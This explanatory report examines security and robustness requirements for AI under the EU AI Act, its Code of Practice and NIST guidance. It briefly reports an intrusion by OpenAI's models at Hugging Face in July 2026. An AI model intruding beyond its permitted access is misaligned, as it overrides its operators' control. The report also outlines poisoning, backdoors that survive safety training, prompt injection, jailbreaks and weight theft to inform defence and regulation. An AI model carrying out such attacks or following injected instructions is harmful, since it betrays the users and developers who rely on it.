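# Security and robustness requirements for AI systems in governance frameworks

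## What do "security" and "robustness" mean for an AI system?

Security and robustness requirements for artificial intelligence require an AI system to keep working when something goes wrong and to withstand people who try to manipulate, disable or steal it. Legislators write these rules into statutes, standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, buyers put them into contracts, and AI companies adopt some voluntarily. The most detailed binding set is in the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as employment, credit or policing, or in regulated products such as medical devices.

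Ordinary software has had security rules for decades, but AI systems needed additional ones because programmers don't specify most of what these systems do. Instead, a developer (whoever builds a model or system) runs a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of data. Nobody can tell from the weights how the system will treat an unfamiliar input. Attackers can therefore interfere in places that ordinary software doesn't have, and repairs are less certain to work.

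### Models, systems and the ways they fail

An AI model, such as a large language model that produces text, is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model together with the software, data connections, interfaces and hardware through which people use it. A customer-service chatbot, for example, includes a language model, a web page, a store of past conversations, a filter on incoming messages and perhaps a link to company documents. Someone who breaks into the conversation store has compromised the system without accessing the model.

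The distinction between a model and a system has legal consequences. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act regulates systems, with general-purpose models as the one exception, while machine-learning researchers mostly study models. They read the Act as requiring an assessment of each component and then of the whole system. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the draft law from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, starts with the whole system. It says a provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) can make up for a weak model with protections elsewhere in the system. The two readings are broadly compatible, because a provider has to find a weak component before compensating for it.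 But the report also warns that some high-risk systems using newer techniques may be unable to comply, whatever combination of measures the provider uses.

Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate properties, and a hospital system that flags possible tumours on X-ray images can fail on any of them. Accuracy is how often the system is right under the conditions its makers planned for. If it misses one tumour in five on images like those in its training data, it is inaccurate. Robustness is the ability to keep performing despite errors, faults, noise or changed conditions. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, and the system starts missing tumours it used to catch, that is a robustness failure, though nobody intended harm. Cybersecurity is the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means keeping its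 secrets, preventing tampering and ensuring people can use it when they need it. Cybersecurity fails if a fraudster alters a few pixels so that the system reports a tumour and an insurer pays out.

The Act does not define accuracy. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as good performance for the intended purpose, measured by a metric the provider chooses. The choice of metric also affects how robustness is measured, because engineers usually express robustness as the accuracy that remains under worse conditions.

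### The main attacks

The common vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, classify attacks by the stage at which they occur, what the attacker wants, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows. It is still the latest final edition. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, with a focus on agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions as well as produce answers. (The draft's announcement has "SI", for super intelligence, where the older edition has "AI".)

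In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples. Crude poisoning degrades the whole model, which is a loss of availability. Researchers showed this by training a spam filter on "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, which made it block legitimate mail too. Subtler poisoning corrupts only chosen outputs and leaves general performance intact, which is a loss of integrity. In a 2017 experiment, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch, a hidden trigger known as a backdoor. Developers of large models collect text and images from all over the web, and some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content.

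Vassilev and colleagues found few real poisoning cases, because the attacker needs some control over training. In the cases they list, the system kept learning from new input. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after users' messages corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter.

In model poisoning, an attacker tampers directly with a model's weights. This can happen in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in updates, any of which may be malicious. It can also happen through the supply chain, when an attacker publishes a ready-made model with a backdoor for others to build on. The main loss is again integrity. Researchers have found backdoors that persisted after the next developer trained the model further, even when that training was meant to make it safer.

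An adversarial example attack changes a model's input without changing the model. Black and white stickers on a road sign and printed spectacle frames on a face have made image classifiers give wrong answers. These attacks compromise the integrity of the output. The attacker does not need inside knowledge of the model. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to the target, and an input crafted against a substitute model often works on the real one.

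Attackers outside the laboratory seldom use mathematical methods to fool AI systems. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain, made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes and some with pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count all of these as evasion. But using a photograph of somebody else is closer to ordinary impersonation than to an adversarial example, so the ID.me figure is weak evidence of how common adversarial examples are.

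Other attackers want information. They can extract training data by sending queries and studying the answers, because neural networks partly memorise what they were trained on. Even learning that a person's record was in the training set can harm that person, for instance if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about a single record, protects against this but makes the model somewhat less accurate. It does not prevent model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to build an imitation that performs about as well as the original, often to prepare further attacks. Developers can cap or screen queries, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers get round such limits.

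Theft of weights is cruder and worse for the developer. The attacker breaks into a server or takes over an employee's account and copies the files. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, look for weaknesses with full knowledge of its workings, and retrain it to remove its refusals. The loss of confidentiality is permanent because nobody can recall a copy. AI 100-2 covers what an attacker can do with control of a model but leaves break-ins on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, so the taxonomy alone gives developers no guidance on preventing theft.

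Prompt injection is an attack specific to systems built on language models. These models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so if an email or web page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it as though the user had typed it. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, relies on a similar flaw. An attacker who controls only a document that the system will later read can still falsify the output, leak the user's data or disrupt the service, and can do more harm if the system is an agent. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that users type in themselves. The best known of those is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. They classify jailbreaks under an additional attacker objective, misuse, because the attacker defeats a restriction on how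 people may use the system.

Denial of service takes away availability. Attackers can flood an AI service with traffic, as they can any website, but with only ordinary access they can also send inputs designed to make the model use far more time and energy on each answer.

### Why a patch often does not hold

A programmer can usually fix a security hole in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines, rewriting them and sending out an update. A weakness that a model has learned can't be fixed this way, because no lines of code are faulty. Nolte and colleagues observe that the usual attacks on models exploit the normal properties of a model that works as designed. For example, a classifier fooled by a sticker is relying on patterns that helped it during training but that people don't use.

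The developer can retrain the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples. This is among the better defences, but it is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call this trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent, while Nolte and colleagues cite researchers who think a model can have both. The developer can also put a detector in front of the model, but detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Tramèr and colleagues later got past 13 published defences by tailoring each attack to the defence, and they urged researchers to test new defences this way and not only against well-known attacks. To be certain of removing the influence of poisoned data, the developer must retrain the model from scratch or from a saved version that predates the poisoning.

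Some defences come with proofs. Randomized smoothing, which uses the answer a classifier gives most often when random noise is added to its input, can guarantee that no change below a given size will alter the answer, but typically for only some inputs. Formal verification checks a network mathematically, but requires too much computation as networks grow. For language models, however, Vassilev (2025) proved in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails blocks every adversarial prompt, although adding rules against newly found prompts still makes attacks harder. NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

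Nobody knows how to build a model free of exploitable weaknesses, so a workable rule has to require a process for finding and responding to attacks, and accept some remaining risk. The rest of the system is easier to secure. Developers can patch its conventional software, and they can limit the damage from attacks on the model by treating it as an untrusted component whose output needs checking before anything acts on it.

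### How resistance to attack moved from robustness to cybersecurity

Machine-learning researchers generally call the ability to withstand attacks robustness, and Vassilev and colleagues use the word that way. When researchers need to be more precise, they use adversarial robustness for deliberate attacks and non-adversarial robustness for noise and changed conditions. The AI Act makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Under the Act, an adversarial-robustness test is therefore evidence about cybersecurity.

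Nolte and colleagues trace the split through the drafting history. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the conceptual basis of the later law. The guidelines' principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience against attacks and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence still listed resilience against attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission first separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the 2021 draft Act, where it put resistance to attack under cybersecurity.

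Recital 27 of the final text, an explanatory passage that refers back to the 2019 guidelines, still treats resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think this is left over from the older scheme, which seems right.

A conflict with another EU law is harder to dismiss. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which governs security certificates, defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents as well as attacks. So an accidental fault that disrupts a network can be a cybersecurity matter under that law and a robustness matter under the AI Act. Yet the AI Act lets a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act count as proof of compliance with its own cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it.

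Intent is also hard to establish from the outside. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial plants whose operators regularly retrain attack detectors because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker can imitate a failing sensor during retraining to teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. The operator would see this manipulation as a robustness problem.

### What makes a requirement binding

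A statute binds because a legislature enacted it and authorities or courts can enforce it. In the AI Act, the articles contain the obligations, the annexes add detail, and the recitals give reasons but are not strictly binding. The articles on robustness and cybersecurity set goals and leave most of the engineering details to other documents.

Many of those documents are technical standards, which specify performance levels, terms and test methods. Standards are voluntary, but in the EU a standard gains legal weight once the Commission accepts it and cites it in the Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Providers may instead demonstrate compliance some other way, but few will want to. NIST's taxonomy has no such status. It is voluntary guidance that becomes obligatory only if a statute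 or contract refers to it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary but closely tied to a statute, the AI Act. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Companies that don't sign still have those duties.

Procurement conditions bind suppliers by contract. A government department can refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier accepts certain security terms, and a supplier that breaks them risks losing the contract. Companies that do not want the business can ignore the terms.

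Company policies, such as a developer's published commitment to protect its model weights, are the weakest of these instruments. The company can change its policy, and outsiders usually cannot enforce it unless a law requires the company to publish and follow a policy or a regulator treats breaking the policy as deception.

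## Why are security duties kept apart from rules on content and incidents?

AI laws and codes usually give security its own article or commitment, separate from the rules on what a system may produce and what a company must do after something goes wrong. These duties start to apply at different times.

Security and robustness duties apply from the design stage and continue for as long as the system is in use. Article 15, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". A provider that leaves a serious vulnerability unfixed can be in breach even if no attacker ever finds it.

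Content rules apply to outputs. They may ban some material, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, or require a company to tell people that an image or a text came from AI. The AI Act's transparency rules require this kind of disclosure, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date their enforcement starts. An output can break a content rule without any attack or malfunction, for example when a user asks for something harmful and gets it.

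Incident rules apply once harm has occurred. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the Commission's draft guidance lists the harms that count: deaths and serious harm to health, severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and major damage to property or the environment. The cause can be bad training data or an intruder.

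Suppose someone talks a chatbot into writing malicious code and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The chatbot's content safeguards have failed, and the developer may have an incident to report, but the developer's servers may be secure. Now suppose a thief copies a model's weights and never uses them. The developer's security has failed badly, yet the model has produced nothing harmful and nobody has been hurt.

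### How the frameworks are laid out

The AI Act separates these duties within a single article for the most capable general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four obligations in Article 55(1): evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Code of Practice expands these into ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or initially limiting access to vetted users. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations against theft and unauthorised release or access. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents.

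Commitment 5 is meant to keep "systemic" risks acceptable, not to set general rules on speech, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that insults one customer. Every signatory to the Code must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Hateful or false content and sexual abuse material appear only among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks.

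The commitments also depend on each other. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its overall systemic risk acceptable, and that judgement must cover both safety and security mitigations because someone who steals a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A company can sign one chapter of the Code and skip the others, as xAI did, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But safety, security and incident reporting share a chapter, so a company can't sign up to protect its weights without also accepting the commitments on safety and incident reporting.

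Robustness against accidents has no commitment of its own. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness requirement in the Act for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. They suggest that the complexity of the political negotiations, particularly over these models, may explain the omission. The Code lists unreliable performance as one possible source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it, but only to the extent that it could contribute to such a risk.

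Two voluntary frameworks from 2023 make similar divisions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "secure and resilient" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". It discusses robustness under "valid and reliable", although its concept of resilience also covers some unexpected events that don't involve an attacker. The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process lists eleven actions for developers. One calls for physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, while another covers sharing information about incidents. Neither framework gives as much procedural detail as the EU Code.

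### What separate duties make possible

The most practical benefit of keeping these duties apart is that each can go to people who know how to do it. A company needs biologists to find out whether a model gives real help to somebody making a pathogen. The Code therefore expects evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and gives a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as examples of qualifications. It treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, and the team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

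Those biologists could do little to check whether an outsider can get into the server room. The Code lists outside security reviews, simulated attacks on networks and buildings, rewards for people who report bugs, and integrity tests on staff for that purpose. Both professions confusingly call some of their work "red-teaming", though doing one kind does not cover the other. Nolte and colleagues point out that red-teaming an AI model means stress-testing it with adversarial inputs, whereas traditional security red teams assess whole systems or networks.

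Separate duties can also have separate limits. A model is exempt from Commitment 6, the security duty, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The duty also ends once the developer publishes the weights, because there is nothing left to steal. Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations, has neither limit. A developer that publishes its weights must still consider what people will do with the model, and the Code requires safety mitigations to take the release strategy into account.

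Secrecy is another reason to keep them apart, though the Code could make more use of it. Details of how a company guards its weights are useful mainly to thieves, while outsiders have good reason to know which dangers a company tested for and what it found. The Code partly protects independent evaluators' ability to publish, since a signatory generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Signatories need to publish summaries of their own reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safety or security mitigations. CSET criticises these limits for reducing public scrutiny. Some secrecy about safeguards is justified because a precise description of a filter helps people get round it, but this is a weaker reason for withholding test results.

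Incident reporting is also easier to require when it is separate from security duties. The Code states that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If every report were an admission of poor security, companies would have a strong reason to decide that nothing serious had happened.

The case for separate regulators is weaker, at least within the AI Act. Signatories of the Code send both their model reports and incident reports to the Commission's AI Office. For high-risk systems, incident reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority must pass on cases involving fundamental rights to the public bodies responsible for those rights. The larger division is between the AI Act and the EU's other security laws, which have their own reporting rules.

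### Is a jailbreak a security failure?

A jailbreak is hard to classify as a security issue or a content issue because it attacks a safeguard and results in harmful content. The attacker steals nothing and usually leaves the model unchanged.

Nolte and colleagues lean towards treating jailbreaking as a security matter, because a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability to get past a safety constraint. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the duties for models with systemic risk, supports this view. It lists "circumvention of safety measures", alongside model theft and unauthorised access, among the things cybersecurity protection should consider. There is also a practical argument for this view. People who write jailbreaks adapt to each new defence, and security teams are used to such opponents and already have ways to take in outside reports, rank weaknesses and retest after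 a fix.

The wording of Article 15 gives this view less support. Its cybersecurity duty covers only attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a customer who types a jailbreak into a chatbot he pays for is an authorised user. Even if the terms of service forbid jailbreaks, which arguably makes that use unauthorised, "third party" is still a poor description of him. The term much better describes a stranger who hides instructions in a web page for someone else's chatbot to read. The Act's security duty for models with systemic risk does not mention unauthorised third parties, so the same jailbreak might count as a cybersecurity problem under the rules for models but not under those for high-risk systems.

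The argument for treating jailbreaks as a content safety problem starts from the harm the output could do. Two jailbreaks may breach a safeguard in the same way, perhaps even with the same prompt, yet one produces a rude poem and the other explains how to make a nerve agent. Only someone who understands the output can tell which one matters. A model might also explain how to make the nerve agent in response to a plain question, and the developer would use much the same remedies, such as more training to refuse or a better filter. These remedies also make the model less useful to ordinary users. A model that refuses every question about toxins is hard to jailbreak on that subject but useless to a toxicologist, and a security team has no special competence to decide how much usefulness to give up.

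The Code treats jailbreaks as a safety matter and does not mention them in Commitment 6, which covers security. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks (further training meant to strip out safeguards). Appendix 3.3 then requires signatories to test the mitigations under that pressure. They must consider how far each mitigation works as planned, how far people have circumvented or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it.

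The recital and the Code classify resistance to jailbreaks differently. This matters because a developer whose model is weaker than a downloadable one is exempt from Commitment 6. If jailbreak resistance fell under that commitment, the developer would have no duty under the Code to maintain it. The Code's arrangement seems better because it avoids this gap and lets people who can judge the harm decide what a model should refuse, while still requiring them to test like attackers. Its weakness is that a safety team may lack people who can attack well, and a security team may assume the problem is someone else's responsibility.

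High-risk systems have no equivalent of Measure 5.1. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the Code contains extensive measures against it. The Code covers only general-purpose models, and this chapter covers only those with systemic risk, so the interpretation of "unauthorised third parties" matters most for systems outside the chapter.

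### Detecting an intrusion and reporting it

Security and incident duties overlap when an attack is under way. Under the security measures in Appendix 4.5 of the Code, signatories install intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team monitors the alerts, contains breaches and restores what was damaged. Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, to detect, respond to and resolve attacks on high-risk systems. Reporting to the authorities is a separate duty with a different purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable.

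Most alerts never lead to a report. A team that blocks an intruder at the first login has done its security work and has no serious incident to report. But reporting depends on detection, because the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company with no duty to monitor its systems could therefore postpone its deadlines by not checking them. The Code also makes signatories prepare for incidents, on the grounds that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the harm.

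The Code and Article 73 set nearly the same deadlines for an initial report, with one important difference.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
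| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

A signatory whose weights are stolen must therefore report within five days, even if nobody has yet misused them. The provider of a high-risk system has to report the theft only if it caused one of the listed harms, which it often will not have. There may be gaps for general-purpose models as well. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

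Security staff and investigators can also want opposite things. After an attack, the security team wants to change the system quickly so that the attacker can't return. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It does not need their permission, so the conflict is manageable if the provider keeps an untouched copy and sends the notice early. A company whose security and legal teams rarely speak could easily fail to do this.

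The bigger drawback of separation is duplicate reporting. Software containing AI can also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. TechInformed (2026) explains that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must report an exploited vulnerability even if no one has been harmed yet, so one attack can start a 24-hour deadline under this law and, days later, a separate deadline under the AI Act. Banks and operators of essential services also have their own additional reporting rules.

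Article 73 reduces some duplicate reporting. If providers of high-risk systems in the Act's listed areas of use, such as employment or credit, already report under an equivalent EU law, the AI Act requires them to notify only infringements of fundamental rights. How much work this saves depends on which laws count as equivalent. In September 2025, the Commission sought comments on its draft guidance and asked companies for examples of how the Act's reporting rules interact with those in other laws (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

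## What does the EU AI Act demand of high-risk systems?

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy, and prescribes no tests. It doesn't apply yet, because a law adopted in mid-2026 postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

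### Which systems fall under Article 15

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex covers only particular uses within each area. In employment, for example, it covers software that ranks job applicants but not software that books interview rooms.

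A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and if EU product law requires an independent assessment of that product before sale.

Providers can decide that some systems listed in Annex III are not high-risk. Under the current Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but nobody has to approve the reasoning before the system goes on sale.

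The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems built solely for scientific research. Spam filters, video games and most chatbots are covered but are not high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply to them. General-purpose models have their own rules, including Article 55 for the most capable ones. Releasing a high-risk system under an open-source licence does not exempt it.

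Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the EU chose to put AI requirements for them into the existing laws on those products. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group, and the European Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI features that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A program that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore excluded, unless a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open.

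The scope of the AI Act's requirements may change again, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act. In those cases, it can limit individual requirements, including those in Article 15.

### Accuracy and consistent performance

Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle.

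Nolte and colleagues object that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". The Act's rule on record-keeping uses "lifetime", which could mean the same as "lifecycle" or could mean only the years in which the system is in use, in which case "lifecycle" might also include design and development. This probably matters less than it seems, because the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to development and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

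"Consistently" is harder to define. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric such as accuracy varies over time, with low variance meaning consistent performance. They acknowledge that some variation is unavoidable and that nobody has said how much is acceptable. Low variance is also not enough by itself, since a system that gets 40% of cases wrong every month would count as consistent. Article 9, on risk management, offers a better starting point. It requires providers to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. A system could then count as consistent if it stays above its thresholds, although the provider still chooses them.

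Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy and robustness but covers cybersecurity only through the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not oblige providers to use any resulting benchmarks.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A hospital buying a tumour-detection system should therefore learn from the instructions if the system performs poorly on images from older scanners. The instructions are written for deployers, so patients may never see them.

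A declared figure can be true and still mislead. If one patient in a hundred has a tumour, a system that never reports a tumour is 99% accurate. Robustness figures can mislead too, because researchers often treat a smaller drop in accuracy from normal to disturbed data as better. Suppose one system falls from 95% to 85% and another from 70% to 68%. The second has the smaller drop, but a hospital would be better off with the first, which is more accurate on both kinds of data. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others, and they want standards and Commission guidelines to cover how providers should choose between them. Until then, it would help buyers to ask for the accuracy figures on both kinds of data.

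### Robustness against faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures. They may use redundancy, such as a backup system or a plan for failing safely, but are not required to. For example, a lift controller might switch to a simple fixed program when its AI component produces an implausible command.

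The Act has a special rule for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their outputs can influence the data they later learn from, creating a feedback loop. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its credit-scoring system wrongly rejects applicants from one district, the bank never gets the repayment data that would correct the mistake, and later training may entrench it. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such biased outputs as far as possible and address any feedback loops that remain.

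Feedback can also affect systems that don't keep learning. People change their behaviour in response to a system's decisions, so the population it is used on gradually becomes less like the one it was trained on. Nolte and colleagues note that the special rule doesn't cover these systems, but argue that providers may still have to address the problem under paragraph 1, because it makes the system less accurate over time. This seems right, since a system whose accuracy steadily declines is not performing consistently.

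Paragraph 4 of Article 15 is less specific than the paragraph on cybersecurity. The article lists several kinds of attack but doesn't mention changes in the data after training, the most common cause of accidental failure. Providers have to infer that "inconsistencies" in the environment include such changes, for example when a hospital gets a new X-ray machine. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and had four specialists classify them. Only 27 dealt directly with risks specific to AI, while the other 60 concerned processes and documents. Eight of the 87 came from Article 15, and six of those dealt with AI-specific risks. The specialists all worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements belonged in the AI-specific group,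 so the exact count deserves little weight.

### Cybersecurity against outsiders

Under paragraph 5, a high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks aimed at weaknesses specific to AI. The paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

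The opening sentence alone would not cover a thief who copies a model's weights or extracts its training data, because neither act alters the system's use, outputs or performance. But the list mentions confidentiality attacks, which suggests that the legislators wanted protection against theft as well. Nolte and colleagues read the paragraph as protecting confidentiality along with integrity and availability.

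"Model flaws" differs from the other items on the list because it isn't an attack, and it has no settled meaning in machine learning. It can hardly mean only ordinary bugs, since the attacks listed beside it work without them. Nolte and colleagues propose reading it as any flaw that lets somebody exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the paragraph's subject, but the term then adds almost nothing to the rest of the list.

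They also propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a non-AI one, such as a program that follows rules written by people. Poisoned training data is AI-specific by this test, because such a program has no training data. A weak database password is not, because it would be just as weak after the replacement.

Other cases are less clear. Spammers misspelled words to get past handwritten keyword filters long before spam filters used machine learning, so replacing an AI spam filter with a keyword filter would remove one way of evading it and introduce another. If weights can be stolen through a badly configured server, replacing the AI removes the weights but leaves the server just as open. The test works best when applied to one precise weakness rather than a general type of attack. Borderline cases matter little, however. Nolte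 and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities, so the general duty of resilience covers a weakness whether or not it is specific to AI.

Nolte and colleagues rely largely on this list when they argue that providers must assess each component, not only the model. It covers training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, each of which needs different protection. The text does not require a separate assessment of each one, and "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement. But it is hard to see how a provider could decide which measures are appropriate without examining the components.

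Combining the results of component tests is more difficult. Suppose a filter misses one malicious input in ten, and the model behind it mishandles one in ten. If the failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred succeeds. But an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both, and may then succeed nearly every time. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions can depend on one another and suggest formally describing how the whole system is evaluated. Component tests help find weak points, but they can't replace a test attack on the complete system.

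Paragraph 5 also leaves out organisational measures. It mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity, while paragraph 4 requires providers to take "technical and organisational measures" for robustness. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both. Organisational measures matter because encryption does little against an employee who gives away a password. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers have an implicit duty to take them. They consider the gap less serious because deployers must take such measures under Article 26.

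That is only a partial answer, because a deployer can't control who has access to the provider's training data. Two other parts of the Act help more. Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the whole Act, and Article 9 requires continuous risk management. A provider must also be able to detect and respond to attacks, which is difficult without trained staff and a clear procedure. The omission looks more like careless drafting than permission to neglect the human side of security.

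### How much resilience is enough

Nolte and colleagues also think the Act's standard for robustness is stricter than its standard for cybersecurity, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest the standards differ because providers can mostly control faults but can't control attackers.

The wording also supports the opposite reading. An unqualified duty to be resilient seems to require a result, whereas "as resilient as possible" allows for limits on what a provider can do. The point about control does not settle the question either, because a hospital can change its scanner without consulting the provider, while only the provider may be able to repair the software that an attacker exploits. In practice the two standards are probably close, because the same rules on purpose, technical progress and remaining risk apply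 to both.

Article 8 partly sets the standard by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The latter means roughly what competent specialists currently know how to do, so the standard rises as methods improve. If comparable tumour-detection systems routinely handle images from several scanner models, a provider will struggle to defend a system that works with only one.

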